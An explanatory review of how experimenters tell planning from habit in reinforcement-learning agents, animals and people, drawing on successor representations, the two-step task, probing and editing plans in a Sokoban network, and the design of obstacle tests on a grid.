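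The agent can adapt this way only if one of its habitual routes passes through the new goal. If the goal moves to (4,7) instead, neither route does, and the table gives every move from the start a value of 0. An agent that had learned M while wandering at random would do better, because every row would have a positive entry for every cell.

A closed passage exposes the stored predictions more reliably. The agent learns M from its own moves. After each step from s to s′, it adjusts row s by

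$$M(s,\cdot) \leftarrow M(s,\cdot) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,\mathbf{1}_s + \gamma M(s',\cdot) - M(s,\cdot)\,\bigr]$$

where α is the learning rate and **1**ₛ is a row with a 1 in column s and 0 elsewhere. Only the row for the cell that the agent has just left changes. Suppose the experimenter again adds walls at (5,6) and (5,7), and lets the agent bump into the first of them from (4,6) until it has learned that the way is shut. The row for (4,6) is now correct, but the rows for (3,6) and (2,6) still predict an arrival at the goal. The experimenter then places the agent at (2,6). It reads 0.53 for (3,6) and 0.43 for (2,5), so it steps right, towards the closed passage. A planner with the same information would step down, because the shortest remaining route takes 11 moves through row 2. With these two walls in place, (2,6) is a diagnostic cell.

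Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, obtained both results in simulated mazes. Their agent first explored at random. They then placed it repeatedly on the rewarded cell, so that it learned about the reward without travelling there, and its values immediately gave the shortest path from the start. When they blocked a corridor and let the agent experience the barrier only from the adjoining cell, it headed for the barrier again on its next trip. No choice of learning rate or other settings made the stored table pass this second test.

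But the same work makes the blocked passage a weaker test, because two modified agents pass it. The first stores T, a table of single-step transitions under its usual policy, and before each choice computes M afresh as M = (I − γT)⁻¹, which equals I + γT + γ²T² + … (I is the table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere). The second stores M and updates it between moves by replaying remembered transitions, substituting the best action now available for the one it actually took. Russek and colleagues therefore added another test, in which the agent learns to fetch a reward from two starting points and then discovers a larger reward in a corner it habitually avoids.

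| How the agent gets its values | New goal | Blocked passage | Larger reward off the usual routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | fails | fails | fails |
| Stored M | passes | fails | fails |
| M recomputed before each choice | passes | passes | fails |
| Stored M with plenty of replay | passes | passes | passes |
| Cached values with plenty of replay | passes | passes | passes |
| Planning with a full model | passes | passes | passes |

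The agent that recomputes M is hard to classify. It predicts the future when it chooses, but only under its old policy, so it doesn't evaluate what would happen if it acted differently several steps later. The agents with replay need time for their background planning. In the third test, the agent that stores M replayed 10,000 transitions between learning of the new reward and choosing. With too little replay, the agent that stores M fails the second and third tests, and the agent with cached values fails all of them. An experimenter who wants evidence of decision-time planning should therefore test the agent immediately after the change or switch off its learning.

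People also seem to rely partly on stored predictions. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, taught people short sequences of states that ended in rewards. They then changed either the rewards or the connections between the later states, without showing the starting states again, and asked people which starting state they preferred. People revised their preferences in both cases, but more fully when the rewards had changed. A planner should do equally well at both, and a pure successor representation should not respond to the changed connections, so the results suggest a mixture. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, write that there is considerable evidence that people and animals use such a representation, but that it was unknown how they learn it.

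### The two-step task

The best-documented case of habits that look like planning comes from the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced to distinguish people who plan from people who repeat what worked. On each trial, the subject chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to state a on 70% of trials (a common transition) and to state b on 30% (a rare one). Option B does the reverse. In each state, the subject then chooses again between two options and may get a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the subject has to keep learning.

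The revealing trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose every option currently has an estimated value of 0.5. The subject chooses A, lands in b, and gets a reward. An agent that just strengthens rewarded choices raises its estimate for A, to 0.75 if it moves halfway towards the reward of 1, and chooses A again. A planning agent raises its estimate for b instead, and works out its first choice from the transitions:

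$$Q(A) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.575, \qquad Q(B) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.675$$

A planning agent that reaches b through a rare transition and is rewarded there switches to B, which is more likely to lead back to b. Researchers therefore took it as the sign of planning if a reward made the subject more likely to repeat its first choice after a common transition and less likely to repeat it after a rare one.

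In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) produced this pattern in simulated agents that do not plan. Most of their simulations used a simplified task designed for animals. Common transitions occur on 80% of trials, and each second-step state offers only one action. The chance of reward is 80% in one of these states and 20% in the other, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials.

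The pattern appeared even in the simple agent that strengthens rewarded choices and ignores transitions, because of a statistical artefact. When this agent has a strong preference, it is usually for the correct option, and the agent will probably repeat that choice whatever happens next. A correct choice leads to a common transition with a reward on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of trials, compared with 16% for a wrong choice. A rare transition with a reward follows 4% of correct choices and 16% of wrong ones. Rewarded trials with a common transition therefore come mostly from times when the agent already had a strong preference, while rewarded trials with a rare transition come more from times when it was unsure. The agent repeats its choice more often after common transitions with a reward, even though the transition itself does not affect what it chooses.

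Akam and colleagues corrected this error by adding a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices. The false sign of planning disappeared for the simple agent, and the real one shrank by about a third for the planning agent. In the original task, the artefact was so weak that they saw no reason to doubt the published human results because of it.

Their other two imitators still pass for planners after the correction. The first, which they call "reward-as-cue", treats the end of one trial as a signal for the next. There are four possible signals, because the last trial ended in a or b, with or without a reward. For each signal, the agent learns by trial and error whether A or B is rewarded more often, and it settles on a fixed rule. The table shows what each agent tends to do after choosing A.

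| Last trial, after choosing A | Strengthens rewarded choices | Plans | Reward-as-cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a (common), reward | A | A | A |
| State a (common), no reward | B | B | B |
| State b (rare), reward | A | B | B |
| State b (rare), no reward | B | A | A |

The last two columns are identical. Reward-as-cue is a lookup table with four rows, which any animal or network could learn, and it contains no information about where A and B lead. It also earned more reward than the agents that strengthen rewarded choices, so training for reward would favour it over them. A longer record of trials distinguishes it from a planner, because its choices depend only on the previous trial, while a planner's are also influenced by earlier trials, with gradually fading strength.

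The second imitator, the "latent-state" agent, doesn't have even that weakness. It assumes that the world is in one of two hidden conditions, "a pays" or "b pays". It estimates the probability of each from the rewards it gets and stores one response for each, A for the first and B for the second. If both conditions start at equal probability and the agent then gets a reward in b, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "b pays" to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. The agent then lowers this to 0.79 to allow for a 1 in 50 chance that the conditions have just swapped. Because the estimate builds up over trials, earlier trials influence the agent's choices with the same fading strength as they do a planner's. The agent also earned about as much reward as the planner. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two only by fitting mathematical models of both to the choices. They had 100,000 simulated trials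 for each kind of agent, and they warn that this method might not work in real experiments, which have far fewer trials and subjects who may mix strategies.

They doubted that these habits explain most of the human results. People typically did about 200 trials after the experimenters had explained the task, and such a habit takes many swaps to learn. They were more worried about animals, which train for weeks. Artificial agents resemble the animals, since nobody explains the task to them and they may train for a billion steps. A network that shows the "planning" pattern after such training has had plenty of time to learn a habit that gives the same choices.

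### Repairs to the task

The original task has another flaw, which is that planning doesn't pay. In the simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner with the best possible settings won on 55.7% of trials and the agent that strengthens rewarded choices on 55.8%. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found no benefit from planning under any settings they tried, and traced this to five features of the task:

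- The chances of reward for different options are too close together.
- They change so slowly that habits can keep up.
- Rare transitions often take a planner to the state it was trying to avoid.
- The second choice gives both states a decent option, so the first choice matters less.
- A single win or loss carries little information about how good an option is.

Removing any one of these made little difference, but removing all five made the simulated link between planning and reward about 230 times as strong. In the redesigned task, subjects chose between two spaceships, each of which always flew to one particular planet, and then collected between −4 and 5 points there. Two pairs of ships served the same two planets. A planner that finds a good payout on a planet after choosing from one pair will use that information when choosing from the other, while an agent that stores a value for each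 ship has to learn about each pair separately.

Kool and colleagues had about 400 people each do one of the two tasks and estimated how much each person planned. They calculated that going from no planning to full planning would raise a person's winnings by about 0.4% in the original task. In the new task, it would raise the average from 0.58 to 1.25 points per trial. People also planned more in the new task. On a scale from 0 (no planning) to 1 (only planning), the median weight on planning was 0.48, compared with 0.27 in the original.

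This repair matters most for negative results. An agent that shows no sign of planning after training on the original task may be able to plan but have had no reason to. In the new task, an agent that only strengthens rewarded choices loses points, so training should push it towards a better strategy. That strategy could still be a habit, though. The ships' destinations never change, so an agent could learn a rule for each pair of ships, such as "after a good payout on the red planet, take the ship to the red planet", and look like a planner without predicting anything.

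Planning can also look like habit. In the original task, a subject might choose a sequence of two moves before the trial starts, say "left, then left". If a rare transition occurs and the sequence is still rewarded, the subject may credit the whole sequence and repeat it, including the first move. It then looks as if the reward simply strengthened the first move, although the subject may have compared all the available sequences beforehand. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, point out that this confusion depends on the task having only two outcomes, money or no money, which look the same whichever state they came from. They used graded rewards instead, from −5 to 5, so that subjects would keep track of which state a reward came from. In their simulations, planning with sequences then no longer resembled habit. In two experiments with the new design, people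 showed signs of both.

To exclude the habits that Akam, Costa and Dayan described, the experimenter has to change where the choices lead. Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021) did this with mice in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. A mouse poked its nose into a top or a bottom port, which lit up a port on the left or the right, where it might get water. The connections reversed from time to time, so if the top port had usually led to the left, it now usually led to the right. A rule such as "after water on the left, choose the top" is therefore right in some periods and wrong in others, but an agent that learns the current connections and plans with them can adjust.

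The 17 mice adjusted their choices somewhat faster after the connections reversed than after the rewards did, with time constants of about 18 and 23 trials. Mice that did a version with fixed connections behaved very differently, which suggests they used another strategy. The best-fitting account of the mice in the reversing task was still a mixture of planning, habit and a tendency to repeat earlier choices.

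Reversals rule out reward-as-cue and the latent-state agent with two hidden conditions, but not an agent that tracks four conditions, one for each combination of which side is rewarded and which way the connections run, and stores a response for each. Such an agent would need much more experience to learn its table. It would also have to infer how its actions currently lead to outcomes, so it would differ from a planner only in looking up the last step instead of working it out. Reversals also don't rule out a successor representation. Each choice leads directly to the next state, so the agent experiences every changed connection from the state where it chooses and can correct the right row of M. Its stored predictions go wrong only when the change is further along the route, as with the closed passage on the grid.

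Akam, Costa and Dayan suggested that experimenters who cannot rule out every such habit by redesigning the task accept that behaviour alone may not settle the matter, and use brain recordings. The mouse study used both a redesigned task and brain recordings. It found activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, that predicted which side port a choice would lead to, separately from whether the mouse would get water there.

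## The case for looking inside the agent

Unlike someone studying a mouse, an experimenter studying a trained network can record every activation (a number that the network computes on the way from observation to action), change any of them, and run the network again from the same point. People who regard planning as a process think that whether an agent plans depends on how it arrives at its moves. They argue that good moves alone can't show this, so the evidence has to come from inside the network.

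In the example grid, the agent that fills in dead ends and a planner both reach the goal in 10 moves. An experimenter who looked inside the first agent would find marks on the two pocket cells but no record of the moves to come, while the planner would contain at least one route. By reading the agents directly, the experimenter would not have to guess which layout makes the rule fail. The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* makes the related argument that reward and success rates alone give an incomplete picture of an agent, and it recommends methods from neuroscience.

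Bush and colleagues set three conditions for saying that an agent plans:

- It forms plans.
- It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

An agent that only looks up stored values fails the first condition, because it never represents a sequence of moves. An agent that produces the same learned route regardless of the board fails the second. An agent that represents a route but chooses its moves by some other means fails the third. Bush and colleagues looked for evidence of each condition in a DRC(3,3), a recurrent network introduced by Guez and colleagues that has three layers and runs three ticks per move. After 250 million training steps, it solved 97.3% of unseen Sokoban levels from the unfiltered set.

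### Reading a plan with a probe

To look for a plan, one first has to guess what form it takes. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends on its neighbours, and the DRC's memory is a grid that matches the board. Bush and colleagues therefore guessed that the network stores its plan as a map, with a note on each square about what will happen there. They looked for two such notes, which they call concepts:

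- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto this square later in the episode and, if so, the direction of the next such step.
- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off this square later in the episode and, if so, the direction of the next such push.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. On the example grid, an agent about to take the route through row 6 would have the following approach directions, where a dot means "never".

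```
row 7   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 6   .  ↑  →  →  →  →  .
row 5   .  ↑  #  #  #  ↓  .
row 4   S  →  .  .  #  ↓  →
row 3   .  .  #  #  #  .  .
row 2   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 1   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
col     1  2  3  4  5  6  7
```

After the agent's first step, the label on (2,4) changes to "never", because the agent will not enter that cell again. An experimenter can fill in the correct labels only after watching the whole episode. If the labels can be read from the network's memory at the start, the memory contains information about moves the agent has not yet made.

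A linear probe tests whether they are legible. It is a very simple classifier that takes a list of activations g and computes one score for each value k:

$$l_k = w_k^\top g$$

The vector w_k contains one weight per activation, and the probe picks the value with the highest score. Training adjusts only these weights, not the network's. The main probes read the 32 numbers at a single square of one layer's cell state, so a probe for five values needs just 160 weights. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes, about 107,000 moves, and tested them on another 1,000 episodes in levels from a separate set.

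Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could score high accuracy by always predicting it. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. The F1 score for each label combines precision (how often the probe is right when it predicts that label) with recall (the share of true cases it finds), and is high only if both are high. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the five labels, so the rare directions count as much as "never".

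Bush and colleagues also trained baseline probes on the raw observation of the board. If a baseline probe did equally well, the prediction would not require anything the network had computed. The table gives the averages of the F1 scores they report for the five values, using probes that read one square.

| Concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
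| Box push direction | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The gap is large, but the baseline is weak. A probe on one square of the raw board can use only whether that square holds a wall, a box, a target, the agent or some combination. The network's memory of the same square already contains information from the rest of the board. When both kinds of probe read a 3×3 block of squares, the baselines rose to 0.46 and 0.52, while the probes on the network reached about 0.9. The comparison shows that the network, not the probe, computed the predictions, but it doesn't show what kind of computation the network used.

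A more basic limit of decoding is that a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the future route of even a purely reactive agent by simulating it. The trained agent always takes its highest-scoring action and nothing in Sokoban happens by chance, so the board and the agent's memory together determine every later move, whether or not the agent plans. The probe has to be simple to rule out such simulation.

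Even a simple probe may decode information that the network never uses or uses for another purpose. The agent that fills in dead ends marks the pocket cells as blocked. A probe could learn to read those marks as "never" and would usually be right, although the agent has no plan. Decoding can therefore support the first of the three conditions, but it provides little evidence for the second and none for the third.

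### How the decoded plans form

Bush and colleagues next applied the probes to every square at once, which produced maps of arrows. The arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, often for the whole level and early in the episode. The maps contained mistakes, more in the agent's own path than in the boxes' routes, but later steps almost always corrected them.

The main evidence on how the network arrives at a plan is how the maps change from one tick to the next. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until the two ends met. Several routes could grow during the same tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at the same time.

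Routes that appeared and then changed are evidence that the network evaluates its plans. In one level, the map after the first tick showed a box going down a corridor to the nearest target. Once the box was in the corridor, the agent would be unable to get behind it to push it sideways, or to reach another box further on. Over the following ticks, a longer route replaced the arrows through the corridor. In another level, the map showed two boxes going to the same target during the first three ticks. One of them could reach only that target, and by the fifth tick the map showed the other box going elsewhere.

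Bush and colleagues selected these examples, five of each kind, from levels they designed to make the plans easy to see. They do not report how often the network corrects an infeasible route in ordinary levels. The changes could come from an agent that predicts where a route leads and rejects it, or from a network that erases arrows wherever two local marks conflict.

A larger measurement used thinking steps, in which the agent receives the same board again but has to stay where it is. Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps (15 extra ticks) at the start of 1,000 episodes and compared the map decoded at each tick with what the agent went on to do. The maps became more accurate over the ticks in all three layers. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, the first author's summary of the study, argues that an agent that merely looked up remembered sequences would have no particular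 reason to improve this way.

Bush and colleagues then built levels that the agent can't solve if it takes the nearest reward first. A box stands next to a target that lies in the only entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target brings an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, so the agent has to push the box out of the way first. They built 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths. With a corridor of length 2, the agent solved at least half of the levels without thinking steps. It needed two thinking steps to do so at length 10 and three at length 14.

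In the examples with the longest corridors, the decoded maps show that the agent's planned path initially led straight into the first box. During the wait, a second path grew backward from the far end of the corridor, one stretch at a time. When it reached the entrance, the first part of the plan changed, and the agent pushed the box aside.

This is good evidence that the network computes its route step by step and that the plan at the entrance depends on what is at the far end. A lookup of complete routes would not explain why longer corridors take longer, but a local rule might. The rule that fills in dead ends also works along a corridor one cell per pass, so it needs more passes for a longer corridor.

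### Walls that appear and disappear

In an obstacle test in the study's appendix, Bush and colleagues could watch the agent's plan as well as its moves. In five levels, they added a wall after the first step, across the route that the network had marked for a box. In all five, the decoded map changed over the next few steps to a route that avoided the wall. In one level, the network first marked a route straight down to the target, then one that went left, down and right.

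In five other levels, Bush and colleagues removed a wall, which opened a shorter route. The map switched to the shorter route in three levels and kept the longer one in the other two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop working on them. Five levels are too few to establish this, but the timing fits. The map switched in both levels where they removed the wall after the first step, and in one of the three where they removed it later.

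All of this evidence is qualitative. Bush and colleagues present ten examples in handmade levels, with no success rate and no comparison agent. The added walls are evidence against an agent that plans a route at the start and then follows it from memory. They don't rule out one that applies learned rules to the current board at every step, since that agent would also respond to a new wall. The two failures suggest that the network repairs a broken route but doesn't always look for a better one, whereas a planner that started afresh at every step would have found the shortcut.

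The network also formed connected routes in levels unlike those it had trained on. Some had five or six boxes instead of four, and others had no agent on the board. In some of the levels without an agent, the plan later disappeared from the network's memory, and Bush and colleagues could not explain why.

### Editing the plan

To test the third condition, Bush and colleagues changed the decoded plan and watched whether the agent followed the change. The probe provides the means. To make the network represent value k on a square, they add the probe's own weights to the activations there:

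$$g' = g + w_k$$

The probe's score for k then becomes w_k·g + w_k·w_k, so it rises by the squared length of w_k. This increase follows from arithmetic and would occur even if the network did not use the information, so the experiment has to test whether the agent's moves also change.

Bush and colleagues designed two kinds of level, each with a short and a long route to the same result. In the "Agent-Shortcut" levels, all the boxes and targets are in one region, and the agent can walk there by either route. In the "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along either route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

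To intervene, the experimenters add the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route at every step. They also add the vector for a direction to one square on the long route (its first square, or the square where the box starts) until the agent has made that move. They count a success only if the agent then solves the level by the long route, so an edit that merely confused the agent would not count.

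Each type had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. For comparison, the experimenters repeated everything with random vectors of similar length. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five trained probes or five random ones.

| Layer edited | Agent route, trained probe | Agent route, random vector | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
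| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors succeeded in about 30% of cases in five of the six comparisons, probably because each level offers only two routes, so almost any disturbance that puts the agent off the short route can send it along the other. Their success also varied widely from one vector to the next, with a standard deviation of over 30 points for agent routes. The trained probes did much better in most comparisons. Their weakest result was for box routes in layer 1, where they led the random vectors by about 25 points. In layer 3, their lead for box routes was more than 76 points.

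In further experiments, very weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones also failed, presumably because they pushed the activations outside the network's normal range. Leaving out the "never" part of the edit reduced success, much more for the agent's own path than for the boxes. This suggests that much of the edit's effect on the agent's path comes from blocking the short route, as a wall would.

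The edits show that the agent's moves depend on the represented route. The decoded maps alone would not show this, because they could be a by-product with no influence on behaviour. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* also reports a plan representation with a causal effect in a network that plays Sokoban.

Bush and colleagues also found a link between the plans and behaviour early in training. They saved a copy of the network after every million steps, up to 50 million, and trained new probes for each copy. They then counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved when given five thinking steps. Copies gained more from the extra time if the probes could read their plans more accurately. They also gained more if their decoded plans improved more over the 15 ticks.

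This correlation is much weaker evidence than the edits. Many abilities improve early in training, so two can improve together even if neither depends on the other. All the copies also come from a single training run.

### Three objections

Bush and colleagues decided in advance what the plan should look like, and a probe can find only what someone has trained it to find. But their guess could have failed, as did a rival guess that the network stores its plan as a list, with one entry for each of the next ten actions. They tested the rival guess with probes that read a whole layer and had 10,240 weights, and these did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. Bush and colleagues conclude that this agent doesn't plan by listing its actions in order, although the result shows only that a linear probe can't read such a list.

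They also tried variants of their two concepts. The probes were somewhat less accurate when the concepts were reversed to record how the agent leaves a square and how a box arrives, so the choice of concepts was not arbitrary. But that choice limited what the study could discover. For example, nobody trained a probe to read how good a route is, and a network that compares routes might well store that information.

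The second objection is that the 200 levels of each type are 25 designs in eight orientations, and each design has exactly one alternative route. The success rates therefore don't show how reliably an edit would steer the agent in ordinary levels, where many routes interact. Some design is unavoidable, though, because experimenters need a known alternative route to check whether an edit worked. The study also covers only one network, whose grid-shaped memory suits a game played on a grid, as the first author concedes in *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*. In their conference slides, Bush and colleagues mention preliminary evidence of planning in a ResNet, which seems to refine its plan from layer to layer, and in a DRC that plays Mini Pacman.

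The third objection is the most serious, because it concerns the second condition. An agent can follow a represented route without having compared it with another. Suppose a network has learned to always mark the route through row 6 on the example grid, and then to follow whatever it has marked. An experimenter could send it through row 2 by adding "never" to the cells of row 6 and "down" to (2,3). This would show that the agent has a plan and acts on it, even though the original plan came from habit.

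Another experiment by Bush and colleagues partly answers this. They again used levels with a box at the entrance to a corridor, choosing 200 that the agent didn't solve without thinking steps. They edited the network's representation of a single square, the target at the entrance, to indicate that the agent would step onto it. With this edit, the agent often pushed the box out of the way and solved the level. The edit contained no instruction about the box, so the network had to combine the information that the agent would walk through the entrance with the fact that a box there would block it.

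The edit worked well in layer 2 and poorly in layer 3, while an edit that directly specified which way to push the box showed the opposite pattern. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan in layer 2 or just after it.

This is closer to evaluation than anything in the route levels, because changing one part of the plan altered another part in a sensible way. But the network could produce the same result with a fairly simple learned rule against pushing a box onto a square it has marked for walking. Whether following that rule counts as evaluation by predicted consequences depends partly on the definition. In either case, the network revised one plan after detecting a fault in it. To show that it also compares alternatives, an experimenter would have to find two candidate routes in its memory, find what makes it prefer one, and reverse the choice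 by editing that.

The evidence is strong for the first and third of the three conditions, since the probes decode routes that the agent later takes and the edits change where it goes. The evidence for the second is weaker because it rests mostly on chosen examples and on the corridor levels.

### An attempt at rediscovery by AI agents

A recent test of automated research bears on whether others would reach the same findings. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, a software environment in which six AI agents based on language models choose research questions, run experiments and read one another's papers. In one task, Du and Chung gave the agents the Sokoban environment and a trained copy of the network, and asked whether such networks form internal plans. They withheld the original study's results and gave the agents no web access.

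Du and Chung had divided those results into 11 findings before the runs. Over three runs, Station's reports recovered an average of 8.33 findings (75.8%). They recovered 99.1% of the findings about probes, 63.9% of those about how plans form and 60.5% of those about interventions. Two other automated systems recovered between 6% and 19% of the total. Station's agents did not discover that plans grow from both ends, which is the basis for the comparison with bidirectional search.

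If the agents worked without knowing the answer, the result is a useful check on the analysis, because they had to choose what to probe and the grading required experimental evidence for each finding. Their success suggests that the readable routes don't depend on a peculiarity in how Bush and colleagues trained their probes.

It is less independent than it looks. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers. The original study appeared in April 2025, and the language models' training data end, according to their documentation, between January 2025 and January 2026, so some models' training data may have included it. Du and Chung acknowledge this and reply that the other systems recovered little, and that remembering a finding would not supply the evidence for it. One of the original authors checked a sample of the automatic grading, without knowing which system had written which report, and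 agreed with 64 of 66 judgements. That supports the grading, but it doesn't rule out that training on the original study guided the models' search.

The design of the task limits it further. The agents were also asked how "these plans" guide behaviour, which assumes that there are some. The score measures agreement with the original study, so a report with good evidence against planning would have scored badly. The agents analysed a trained network supplied with the task, so their results can't show whether another training run would produce the same kind of plan. Their failure to find plans growing from both ends isn't evidence against such growth, because Du and Chung report that the agents often struggled to build deeper explanations on their early results. A proper replication would start from newly trained networks and give as much credit for finding no plan as for finding one.

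## How to build an obstacle test that tells the explanations apart

An obstacle test can be more systematic than the handful of wall changes that Bush and colleagues tried in Sokoban, and it doesn't require access to the agent's internals. The experimenter works out which move each explanation predicts at a given cell, changes a wall so that the predictions differ, and records what the agent does before it reaches the changed wall.

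### Blocking a familiar route

The test needs an agent that has trained on many layouts and then practised on the example grid until it takes the upper route every time. An agent trained only on the example grid would never see the walls move, so it would have no reason to take their positions into account. It would then fail any test with new walls, but only because its training never rewarded anything better.

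The grid also needs an extra wall, because its upper and lower routes both take 10 moves. A searching agent could choose either route, so a switch between them might be arbitrary. Placing the wall at (4,2) throughout practice and testing forces the lower route down to row 1 and lengthens it to 12 moves.

```
row 7   .  .  .  .  A  C  C
row 6   .  .  .  .  A  .  .
row 5   .  .  #  #  #  .  .
row 4   S  .  .  .  R  .  G
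row 3   .  .  #  #  #  .  .
row 2   .  .  .  #  .  .  .
row 1   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
col     1  2  3  4  5  6  7
```

During practice, # and R are walls and the cells marked A and C are open. For the main test, the experimenter closes the upper route by adding walls at both A cells, (5,6) and (5,7). The agent sees these walls from the first time step. A searcher finds the upper route blocked, so it turns down at (2,4) and takes the lower route, which is 11 moves from there. An agent with a cached route turns up as usual and runs into the wall at (5,6) on its fifth move from (2,4). If it then walks back and takes the lower route, it needs 20 moves in all, not counting the failed one, compared with the searcher's 12.

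A searcher may also turn down at (1,4), because the path through (1,3) is just as short. The experimenter should therefore record whether the agent's first vertical move is up or down, wherever the agent makes it. The total number of moves is less useful because, on the example grid, it would be the same for an agent that walks up to the new wall and then takes the best way back as for one that turns down immediately and later wastes eight moves. *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations* closed paths in a maze after training successor-representation agents, then scored the agents by their steps above the minimum, which has the same problem.

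A wrong turn doesn't prove that the agent never searches, because it may search only a few moves ahead. The experimenter can check this by moving the block closer. Walls at (4,6) and (4,7) would stop the cached route on its fourth move from (2,4), and walls at (3,6) and (3,7) would stop it on its third. If the agent moves down for a near block but not for a far one, limited search depth is a plausible cause.

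Some agents fail an obstacle test because the path is too long, and others fail because the goal looks close. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) separates these two causes in models that solve mazes by generating a video of a marker moving to the goal. In its "detour" mazes, the difficulty came from the length of the path, and no attempt succeeded when the detour took 12 moves. In its "decoy" mazes, the models followed a visual shortcut even when the valid path was well within the length they could solve.

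### Controls for the new walls

An agent might turn down because the upper half of the board looks strange, without predicting where any route leads. To test this, the experimenter puts two walls at the C cells, (6,7) and (7,7), instead. This adds the same number of walls in the same part of the board, but the upper route still takes 10 moves. An agent that avoids anything new in the upper half turns down in both tests, so the evidence for search is that the agent turns down in the first test but keeps going up in this one.

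An agent might also have a habit of turning down whenever its usual response is weak. To test for this, the whole experiment can be repeated with a second agent trained on a vertically reflected board, where it has to switch from the lower route to the upper one. Another check is to block the route the agent doesn't use, with walls at (5,1) and (5,2). These walls form the same shape against the edge of the board as the original walls, but they give the agent no reason to change course.

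### Opening a wall

In the opposite test, the experimenter removes the wall at R, (5,4). This opens the back of the pocket and cuts the shortest route from (2,4) from 9 moves to 5. A searcher goes straight through, while an agent with a cached route still goes over the top.

However, a distance-greedy agent also goes straight through. The practice board rules out pure distance greed, since the agent goes up there, but it doesn't rule out a mixture. An agent could go straight whenever the row to the goal is clear and follow its stored route otherwise. It would go up on the practice board and right on the opened one, as a searcher does. Removing (5,4) therefore distinguishes search from a purely cached route, but not from this mixture.

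Running the main test backwards solves this problem. The agent practises with the A walls in place, so it learns the lower route of 12 moves. The experimenter then opens (5,6) and leaves (5,7) closed, which creates an upper route of 10 moves. At (2,4), a searcher goes up, an agent with a cached route goes down, and a distance-greedy agent goes right, into the pocket. The mixed agent also goes down, because the row to the goal is still blocked. The reversed test works because the shortcut begins with a move that brings the agent no closer to the goal.

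Failing to use a shortcut opened by removing a wall is weaker evidence against planning than failing to go around an added wall. An added wall blocks the old route, so the agent can't reach the goal until it changes course. When a wall is removed, the old route still works, and an agent that keeps to it only takes more moves than it needs to. A planner that stops searching once it finds a workable plan would behave this way.

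Removing an obstacle needs its own control, even though it makes the task easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on simplified versions of the tasks they had trained on, with changes such as different colours or easier gameplay, and found that they systematically failed. An agent that behaves oddly after a removal may therefore be reacting only to a board that looks different. On the practice board, removing the wall at (3,3) opens a hole in the floor of the pocket but leaves the upper route the shortest. If the agent also abandons the upper route after this change, its response to a real shortcut is little evidence of whether it plans.

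### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the predicted move from (2,4) on the agent's first trial after each change. The last column is for the reversed test, in which the agent has practised with the top closed.

| Explanation | Practice board | Add (5,6) and (5,7) | Add (6,7) and (7,7) | Remove (5,4) | Reversed test: open (5,6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance greed | right | right | right | right | right |
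| Cached route | up | up | up | up | down |
| Successor representation | up | up | up | up | down |
| Learned layout rule | up | down if the rule covers such blocks, otherwise up | up | right if the rule covers such openings, otherwise up | up if the rule covers such openings, otherwise down |
| Search | up | down | up | right | up |

Changing walls doesn't separate a cached route from a successor representation, but moving the goal can.

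The learned layout rule is harder to distinguish from search. A narrow rule fails some of these tests, but a broad enough one matches search in every column. An agent can pass the main test and its control using only the rule "if walls join the central block to the edge of the board, go round the other side".

### Seeing, touching and relearning

These predictions hold only if the agent can see the whole board. Otherwise a planner with an outdated map also goes up at (2,4), because it doesn't know about the wall. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a maze with a 10×10 grid of removable floor sections. People explored a virtual version in which fog hid everything except the adjacent sections and one distant landmark. A simulated planner used A\* on an internal map, which it corrected only from the sections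 next to it. After the layout changed, it sometimes chose poor paths until it had explored.

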